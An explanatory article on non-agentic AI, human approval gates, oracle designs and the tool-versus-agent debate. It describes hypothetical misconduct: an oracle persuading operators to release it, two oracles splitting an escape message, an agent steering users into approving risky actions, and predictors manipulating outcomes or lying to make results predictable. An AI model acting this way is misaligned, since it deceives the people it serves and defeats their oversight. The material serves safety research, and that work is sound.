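# Non-agentic AI: systems that only give outputs and leave consequential action to human approval

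## What makes an AI system non-agentic

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence that answers questions, makes predictions or gives recommendations without pursuing goals of its own. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and takes steps to reach an outcome, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. Researchers who favour non-agentic systems mostly worry about what a very capable agent would do to achieve a goal its makers specified badly. They hope to keep using AI for forecasts, diagnoses and drafts while leaving action to people.

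Requiring human approval before anyone acts on a system's output is a separate safeguard from building the system without goals. A hospital, for example, can require a doctor to approve every treatment that a program suggests, whether or not the program has goals. The two safeguards fail for different reasons, and a system can have either without the other, although people often discuss them as a single idea.

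### Agency in three parts

Economists and computer scientists usually describe a rational agent as something that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses the action with the best expected result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also defines agency mainly in terms of choice, but divides it into three ingredients that a system can have in varying degrees.

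A system's affordances are the actions open to it, which determine the outcomes it can cause. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, gives three examples in increasing order of affordances: a weighing scale can only display a number, a chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

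Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one state of the environment to another when the two are otherwise alike. Both papers count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They do not count a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. But if the designers give one category double weight, the classifier does have a preference. By this strict standard, cancer-screening software has a very slight goal if its designer penalises a missed tumour more than a false alarm, as a designer may well do. Such software is no cause for fear, which is one reason to treat agency as a matter of degree.

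Intelligence, the third ingredient, covers learning, memory and reasoning.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of human control. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues made the weaker claim that removing one "substantially reduces" the risk. This is easier to defend because engineers rarely remove any of the three completely. Both papers propose restricting affordances and goals together in a design called Scientist AI, a predictor that is not trained to favor particular outcomes.

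A non-agentic predictor could still know a great deal about goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. A system can therefore model agents that scheme without scheming itself.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm fits this definition because it will set a new price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. The paper motivates the definition with the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and stops the water. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay where it is if someone widened the pipe. Preferences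 are hard to see from outside, and an observer who looked only at the result might suppose that the rock was there to stop the water.

In the smallest worked example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left wins it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances of winning swap, and the mouse starts going left. The mouse is an agent because its behaviour depends on what its actions would bring about.

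The test improves on definitions based only on what a system actually does, which can count a rock as an agent. It is also harder to apply, because the investigator must be able to change the consequences of an action and let the system learn about the change. This is easy in a software simulation but much harder in a working hospital.

### Having no goals and having no means to act

A non-agentic system does not choose its outputs to bring about some state of the world. An output-only system affects the world only through what people do with its answers, and it may or may not have goals. A system can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

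| | Can only produce answers | Can act directly |
|---|---|---|
| **No goals** | A weather model that outputs a chance of rain | A pressure predictor wired to a valve |
| **Goals** | A confined system that tries to sway its operators | An autonomous software agent |

The weather model is both non-agentic and output-only. It does not pick its forecasts for their effects, though people can still plan badly around a wrong one.

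A system that pursues goals is still an agent even if it can only produce outputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI system on an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can interact with its human operators. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, goes further and counts a question-answering system in a lasting relationship with the world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control and a narrower channel. This is right about systems that choose their text for its effects, but applying it to every system that emits text would make a weather model an agent too.

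A content recommender can be a milder version of the confined goal-seeker. It only shows people things, but if its designers reward it for clicks, it may get the most clicks by nudging users toward more predictable opinions. Earlier researchers had proposed rewarding it for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, and judged that this removed the incentive to influence users. Kenton and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past user data, as they commonly do, the recommender's behaviour still adapts to how its content changes people's minds.

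A predictor wired to a valve can affect the world without having goals. It estimates the pressure in a tank, and a fixed rule opens the valve when the estimate passes a threshold. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a system with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. That holds for the predictor alone, but the rule turns its estimates into actions, so a wrong estimate can open the valve without human approval. This is an ordinary engineering error, and an engineer can reduce the danger by limiting the flow or adding a human check.

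An autonomous software agent has goals and the means to pursue them. Given a broad request, it makes its own plan, runs code and revises the plan when something blocks it.

Definitions of "agentic" vary. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls a system agentic if it has either goal-directed control or access to an environment. That definition may suit programmers, but it groups the valve controller with the persuader, whose remedies have little in common.

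A system's place in the table can change with how it is used. A user could repeatedly ask a goal-free predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a simple program carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. The combined system would then be an agent, even though the predictor itself had not changed. Bengio and colleagues list this among the possible misuses of their own design.

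### Three hard cases

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off to keep a room near a set point. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so under the causal test it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process adapts to consequences, but the program generally stops adapting once its makers freeze it.

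A finished model can fail the test for agency and still behave in ways that its training selected because of their results. Anyone who calls a system non-agentic should therefore be able to say how it was trained.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that before calling something an agent, an observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Observers can decide each of these differently. Even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, can be described as a device whose goal is 20 degrees. Kenton and colleagues concede a similar point about their own method, which can label the same variable differently depending on what else the modeller includes.

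The objection is sound, but it matters less for safety work than for philosophy. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among frames, but an engineer has fairly good reasons to prefer one. The system's boundary should include everything that runs together, including the code around the model, and the analysis should cover training. People who accept this frame can still disagree about whether a system is an agent, but they will be discussing the same system.

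Suppose someone asks a chess program for a single move. The program is output-only, because a person will move the piece, but it is also goal-directed within the game. Whether it passes the causal test depends on how it works. A program that searches through possible continuations will recommend different moves if a user changes the rules in its settings, but a neural network that proposes a move without searching will keep playing by the old rules until someone retrains it. Neither kind of program poses much risk, because its intelligence and goals are limited to chess.

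A chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify. It is built on a language model, which learns to predict human text, and neither Bengio's group nor LawZero regards that prediction as goal-directed. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and this can introduce goals. A prompt can also introduce them, since a model that imitates human writing will imitate humans who want things. A chatbot also passes the causal test more easily than a frozen game-player does. Its weights do not change, but a user can tell it in plain words that its answers will have different consequences, and its answers may change accordingly. Because "chatbot" describes an interface, the label does not show whether a system is an agent, and many chatbots can now also search, run code and send messages.

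### The authorisation gate

The second safeguard, requiring human approval, lowers a system's autonomy without changing its goals or tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, which is how far a system's designers let it operate without its user. For example, an agent that can call only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may ask for approval before every step.

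Few people would want to approve everything, so the requirement normally covers only consequential actions, meaning those that are hard or impossible to undo or that affect someone's health, rights, money or safety. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI in companies, gives as examples permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and releasing sensitive information outside an organisation. Someone has to decide which actions count as consequential, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably identify them. A consequential action wrongly classed as routine never reaches a human. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one solution, in which fixed rules forbid some actions and permit others according to how reversible and how damaging they are, and a person decides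 on any action the rules don't cover.

An authorisation gate blocks a proposed action until a named person approves it. How much protection it gives depends on who that person is, what they can see, and what happens if they do nothing.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements from earlier work for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A junior employee who cannot refuse without getting into trouble lacks that power. A manager who gains from every approval may lack fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

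The approver needs to see more than a recommendation and a button. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standards, advises designers to let users visualise the consequences of a decision and to make other sources of information as prominent as the automated one, so that users can look for evidence against it.

Designers most easily go wrong in deciding what happens when the user doesn't respond. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, approval lets the action continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or puts it on hold. In the middle tier of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user gets a notification and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. If the user is away, the action goes ahead without anyone approving it, so only the UPA arrangement requires human approval. The FAA standard ranks the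 two as separate levels of automation. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends a lower level than either, at which the system should do no more than suggest a preferred option.

### What a gate lets through

A person who must approve an AI system's actions can fail to check them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers both following wrong machine advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors among people using faulty prescribing alerts.

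Requiring human approval mainly guards against errors in what a system proposes. If a program fails to detect a dangerous drug interaction, it proposes nothing, and the reviewer has nothing to reject. To catch such omissions, someone would also have to review the cases where the program proposed nothing.

For wrong proposals, the arithmetic is short. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops, and

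errors that pass = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the reviewer stops 30 of the 50 errors and 20 go through. At the same rates, 2,000 errors would go through in 100,000 recommendations, and more would if reviewers became less alert at the higher volume.

Reviewers probably won't keep catching the same share of errors as a system improves. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Lowering the error rate can therefore lower the catch rate too. If the developers halve the error rate to 2.5% and the catch rate stays the same, 10 errors pass. If the catch rate falls to 20%, the number is back to 20, and if it falls any further,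 the improved system does more harm than the original.

The formula also assumes that wrong proposals are accidental. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Its worst proposals would then be the most likely to be approved, and a catch rate measured on honest mistakes would be a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch them. A system without goals can also make errors that reviewers tend to miss, but it does not choose them for that reason. This is probably the best argument for using the two safeguards together.

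Reviewers also reject good advice. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 recommendations are correct. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 4% of those (a figure chosen for illustration), 38 good recommendations are lost, more than the 30 errors the gate stopped. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people tell a real signal from noise. In that theory, a reviewer who only becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also refuses more good proposals. To catch more errors while refusing fewer good proposals, the reviewer needs more skill or better information.

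Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the gate in the example does more good than harm if stopping an average error is worth more than about 1.3 good recommendations. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer behaves as before, the gate stops 6 errors and blocks about 40 good recommendations, so stopping each error has to be worth nearly seven good recommendations. That condition is easy to meet for an irreversible bank transfer that the customer can resubmit the next day if it is blocked, but it may not be for an urgent treatment.

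## Oracles: systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea as a way to use a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) whose goals might be flawed. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

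The proposal appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon work out how to give a powerful AI the right values. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) report that supporters hope an oracle would let researchers postpone that problem and perhaps help them solve it. Sarma and Hay count existing computer algebra systems, which solve equations on request, as primitive oracles for mathematics.

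Even an output-only system affects the world through its readers, and a clever enough oracle could persuade its operators to release it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an operator's kindness would not prevent this, because the oracle could offer to end poverty and disease. Sarma and Hay list the usual precautions: containing the machine physically, running it in a simulated world and watching it, accepting only "yes" or "no" as answers, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate its operators over many conversations. Even if an oracle never manipulated anyone, some users would still push for it to act for them, and this pressure is the main issue in the debate over tool AI.

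Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essay *Dreams of Friendliness* asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers. If it doesn't, it won't warn anyone that an answer is about to do harm, but if it does, its makers still have to give it good values. Later designs mostly give up the warning so that the oracle has nothing to gain from how readers react.

### Predictions that make themselves true

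An oracle can do serious damage without trying to escape. Suppose a bank's customers follow an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle announces a bank run, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 99%. If it announces calm, the chance is 10%, the same as if nobody had read an answer. The oracle's makers reward it with one point for each correct forecast. Announcing a run earns 0.99 points on average and announcing calm earns 0.90, so the oracle announces a run and very likely brings down a bank that would otherwise very likely have survived.

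A reviewer would find the oracle's record excellent. Requiring human approval to publish the forecasts would protect the bank only if the approver considered how each forecast would affect the customers, as well as whether it would come true.

A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts once people read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces concern about such predictions to a debate that began in the 1920s over whether anyone could forecast social events at all, if a public forecast could cause or prevent the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reactions don't jump as the forecast changes. There may be several correct forecasts, however, and then there must be some way to choose one.

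Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Researchers usually score probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true probability, provided that the report can't influence the event. In the bank example, reports of 99% and 10% both become accurate once customers have read them, but their expected squared errors are 0.0099 and 0.09, so the oracle still does better by reporting 99%. Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that such rules give better expected scores for more predictable outcomes, and gives the example that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one. The rules therefore reward an influential oracle for making the world more predictable.

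An oracle that maximises its score may not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have read it. In their own bank-run example, the chance of a run after the oracle reports a probability p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

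which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. A report of 100% would be false, because the chance of a run would then be 94.6%, but its expected error is only 0.054. The oracle would therefore do best by announcing a certain run. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

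A weather model trained on past records does not have this incentive, because its answers could not have changed those records. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, expect a system trained this way to keep answering as if its answers had no effect, even where they do. The incentive appears when the outcomes that determine a system's score come after people have read its forecast. A stock predictor in that position could forecast that a company's shares will become worthless, frighten investors into ruining the company, and receive a perfect score. Hudson adds that the incentive could also arise by accident. A model might learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several models proved most accurate in use.

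### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs intended to be safe however intelligent the oracle is. It assumes a worst case in which the oracle maximises its reward, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward. Under those assumptions, an oracle that uses neither design gives an answer that gets it released.

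Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, a machine erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits for the real outcome, and scores the hidden answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. To maximise R, the oracle reports the value it expects F to have in a world where nobody reads the report. Nothing it writes can alter that value.

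Suppose the machine erases one bank forecast in a hundred. Announcing calm then earns 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 points on average, and announcing a run earns 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. In the other 99 cases, an announced run would almost always happen, but the oracle would earn nothing for predicting it. So it announces calm, and the chance of a run stays at 10%. The oracle would also earn nothing for an answer that persuaded people to release it.

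This works only if the shutdown happens before anyone reads the answer, the oracle pursues only the current episode's reward, and the scoring machine resists tampering. The scoring machine may be the weakest point, because it still receives the answers that people never see.

The questions also have to be precise enough for a machine to score the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Learning is slow too, because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but people would lose more answers.

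Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone read it, the company made a fixed profit, which ranged from 0 to 25 across the companies. If people read the forecast, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the correct forecast is 6 if it is erased, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have stayed true after publication, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the erased forecasts but not for the ones people read.

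The gap matters most when the answer would change the future being asked about. If a charity asks which research team to fund, the oracle predicts a world in which nobody received its advice, and the best team may have no money there. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong suggested a partial solution. The funders promise that if they never see the answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform any other. The oracle is now predicting a world in which teams do get funded, but the funders have to keep their promise and fund random teams whenever an answer is erased.

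### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The operators draw up a list of answers they think are safe, and the oracle picks one. If the list contains only "yes" and "no", it is hard to see how the oracle could use either one to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Because this estimate would be mostly guesswork, they would have to set it low.

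Because people act on the answer and see what follows, this oracle can answer questions that defeat the counterfactual one. For example, investors could ask which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week, and give the reward

R = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company) ÷ (number of companies − 1).

With five companies, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for picking the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. To choose a research project, a funder could pay for both the oracle's pick and a random project, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turned out than the random one. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective.

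A short list does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the list contains only "run" and "calm", the oracle in the bank example still answers "run", because 0.99 is more than 0.90. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave a blank reply. The bank question fails this test because the best answer is "calm" if the oracle gives a blank reply and "run" if it answers.

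Answers that are safe individually can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If the operators can't check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a message that gets both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose splitting questions only into parts that people can verify one at a time, and rewarding and shutting down each oracle before starting the next. For the same reason, a single oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

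### Separating incentive from ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show why erasure changes the oracle's incentives in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark an agent's decision and its reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer, and another from the state of the world to the reward, because someone grades the answer against what happened.

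An agent has an incentive to control a variable if doing so would raise the best reward it can expect. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the variable to the reward, after one deletes the arrows for observations that are useless to the decision. The ability to control the variable requires a chain of arrows from the answer to the variable. Unlike an ordinary oracle, a counterfactual oracle never has the incentive and the ability at the same time.

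| | Can the answer change the world? | Does the reward depend on the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, the machine erases it | No | Yes |

In the bank example, the oracle's reward depends on whether there is a run only when customers have not seen its answer. If they see the answer and panic, the reward is already fixed at zero.

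Everitt and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks represents the same design as a twin network, which pairs the actual world with a counterfactual one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world.

The argument holds only if the diagram is accurate. The diagram has no arrow from an erased answer to the world. But if a technician reads an erased answer in a log file and mentions it to a friend at the bank, that answer can affect the outcome on which the reward depends.

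### Erasing the answer only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures from the real world into the oracle's model of it. The oracle first learns from experience how the world works. It then plans inside an altered model, in which people always see a blank screen, and chooses the answer that best predicts what happens there. It displays that answer on the real screen. In the bank example, the customers in the model see nothing and the chance of a run is 10%, so the oracle predicts that there will be no run.

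This avoids wasting answers on real erasures. But the oracle must predict how people behave when they see a blank screen without ever having observed it, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures provide those observations. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, to estimate what customers do without a bank forecast, the oracle could use data from days when someone asked it about the weather. If it wrongly inferred that the lack of a forecast frightens customers, it would announce a bank run, and nothing in the design would correct the error.

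Both versions of the counterfactual oracle still choose answers to earn a reward. They are output-only systems with goals, unlike the proposed Scientist AI.

### Second opinions and rival oracles

When an answer is erased, operators will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them to put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate it. Suppose that, after an erasure, the bank's regulator asks an ordinary oracle that is rewarded for accuracy. That oracle announces a run, which raises the chance of a run after an erasure to 99%. The counterfactual oracle predicts what happens after an erasure, so its best answer becomes "run", and people panic in the 99 cases out of 100 when they read it.

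A rule against asking twice may be enough inside one organisation, but other organisations may have oracles too. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle and independently erase 1% of its answers. If each oracle expects the other to forecast calm, both forecast calm. But if each expects the other to forecast a run, a run is likely even when its own answer goes unread, so both forecast one. The forecasts are then self-fulfilling again, although neither oracle gains anything by causing a run.

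The obvious fix is to use a single random draw that erases all the answers together. Without a shared draw, both firms' answers would go unread only once in 10,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke already let one oracle answer several questions under the same erasure and reward it with the sum of its scores, and firms could extend this to several oracles. Rivals would have to agree to do so, though, and might struggle to check that everyone complied.

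### When the unread world is the wrong one

Heitzig raises a more basic objection, that a counterfactual answer assumes nobody will read it and so describes the wrong world once someone does.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is more useful for some questions than for others. It suits warnings since, as Holtman points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. In the bank example, the chance of a run is 10% whether customers read "calm" or nothing, so the forecast stays accurate after they read it. In the company experiment, a forecast of 6 was too low by nearly a quarter. The gap between forecast and outcome probably grows as people rely on the oracle more. If a finance ministry based all its policies on an oracle's advice, the oracle would still forecast what would happen if the ministry had no advice.

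One alternative is to ask the predictor what would happen after each action that people might take in response. This gives it a new way to manipulate them, which Hudson illustrates with an example from earlier work. A manager must choose between two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the predictor falsely gives the better plan a 20% chance, the manager picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, this raises the predictor's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56. Hudson proposes using two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. A lie that steers the manager towards a more predictable plan then raises both scores equally, so it doesn't increase the liar's reward. The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this kind of training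 also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

Another option is to have the oracle forecast the world in which people have read its answer, but prevent it from choosing among the fixed points to suit its score. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training that treats the outcome of the last forecast as settled, adjusts the forecast to match it, and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast, but which one depends on the starting point. In their bank-run example, a first forecast of 55% drifts down to 10%, while a first forecast of 65% drifts up to 90%. The oracle pursues no aim in either case, but the bank's survival depends on where training happened to start.

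Heitzig would avoid the accident by having the oracle report a set of values under a fixed rule. The oracle starts with its forecast of what happens if it says nothing. It then adds every outcome that would follow from announcing any part of the set so far, and repeats this until the set stops growing. For simple questions where people react smoothly, the answer can be a range from that first forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from it. In the company experiment, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

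Some ranges are too wide to be very useful. In Heitzig's example of a founder who asks about her start-up's chances, a version of the rule that includes every fixed point returns "10% to 90%". The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many answers that nobody has announced, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn to do that.

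## Tool AI and the argument that tools become agents

Tool AI is advanced AI that works out the best course of action and shows it to a person without carrying it out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Users who don't like the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that tricking them would serve.

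Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute's researchers hoped to work out safe goals for a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if 100 highly intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it, so an AI without goals seemed to him a better option.

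As Karnofsky defined them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so Karnofsky expected the same to be possible in very advanced AI. His tool is both non-agentic and output-only. He contrasted it with an oracle, which he took to be an AI with its own goals that people had trapped in a box.

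### Yudkowsky's reply

About a month later, Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a system which only shows people plans is easy to describe in English but hard to turn into a safe program. A planner can't consider every possible plan, so its suggestion depends on its search shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. People may also be unable to check the suggestion. Deep Blue, for example, could justify a chess move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations.

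Designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but then the program has a reason to influence what people believe. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This could happen only if the program chose its words for their effect on the patient. Google Maps doesn't do that, because it scores routes and shows the highest-scoring one in a fixed display. The objection is stronger against chatbots, since developers often train them to give answers that people rate highly. If a tool's explanations are optimised for their effect on the reader, it has become an output-only system with goals.

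Even an honest tool AI might recommend that its owners let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same debate, points out that the AI may be the most capable resource they have, so this may be the best plan. The owners could still refuse. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worked out precisely how much safer it is to have a human approve an AI's suggestions.

### AI as a set of services

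In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, and that developing new services could be one of those tasks. His main example is a translation system, which completes its task when it returns the translated text. Knowing more about psychology, history or chemistry would make it better, but training for quality and low cost would reward it only for applying that knowledge to the text it was given. Some services in this model are agents, but their tasks are also bounded.

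Since then, developers have built language models that can each translate, write code and hold conversations. The boundaries Drexler described now depend largely on how a developer trains and instructs a general model for a particular job, and a user can often cross them with a new request.

Drexler also explained how to train an adviser without giving it a reason to manipulate its clients. Suppose a plan would earn a client $100, and the client has a 40% chance of following it if the adviser describes it honestly and a 90% chance if the adviser exaggerates. If developers reward the adviser for the money the client actually makes, an honest description gets an average reward of $40 and an exaggerated one gets $90. If they reward it for what the plan would earn if followed, both descriptions get $100, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

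Developers often see results only from clients who took the advice. An adviser scored on the average of those results would score higher by discouraging clients with difficult problems from taking its advice, so the developers would have to correct for who followed it. Drexler himself warned that competition for customers may favour appealing advice over good advice.

### The economic argument for agents

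The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic half of his argument starts from the premise that people want results and accept advice only as a substitute. For example, drivers follow directions from Google Maps but would rather reach their destination without driving.

Products released by 2025 and 2026 largely support this argument. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, sells driverless rides in several American cities. Coding assistants used to suggest the next few lines, but the leading ones now edit files, run tests and fix their own mistakes. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the shift to business sense and to what users want. But there is still demand for tools, since many people use Google Maps and do their own driving.

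Gwern next argues that human review limits speed. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the time. If human review takes half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed.

As AI systems get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, which strengthens the incentive to remove it. If a system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it, removing the check saves 10% of the time. If a later system does the job in one hour, removing the same check saves 50%. Review already takes up a large share of the time when people use coding agents, and at least one developer now lets a classifier approve many actions that used to need the user's approval.

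By the same arithmetic, there is less reason to remove the reviewer when another step is slower. If a drug trial takes 1,000 days and a doctor spends one day deciding whether to start it, removing the doctor saves about 0.1% of the time. Gwern's premise is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers.

The argument also assumes that people eventually stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves.

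Chess is unusually favourable to this premise because every game has a clear result, so players can measure whether their interventions help. A hospital would find it much harder to learn whether its doctors improve on a program's advice. A patient may also have a right to decide which risks to take, however good the program is. But where overseers lose skill as they intervene less, Gwern is right that keeping them doesn't guarantee safety.

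The last premise is that competitors who remove the human will beat those who don't. Readers had already made this point in 2012 in comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, citing trading programs, autopilots and guided missiles. Karnofsky replied to the racing argument that anyone reckless enough to launch an unsafe agent to gain power would also ignore theories about how to make it safe. He recommended security measures to stop people from launching such agents. That may be the right remedy, but people would still be tempted to launch them.

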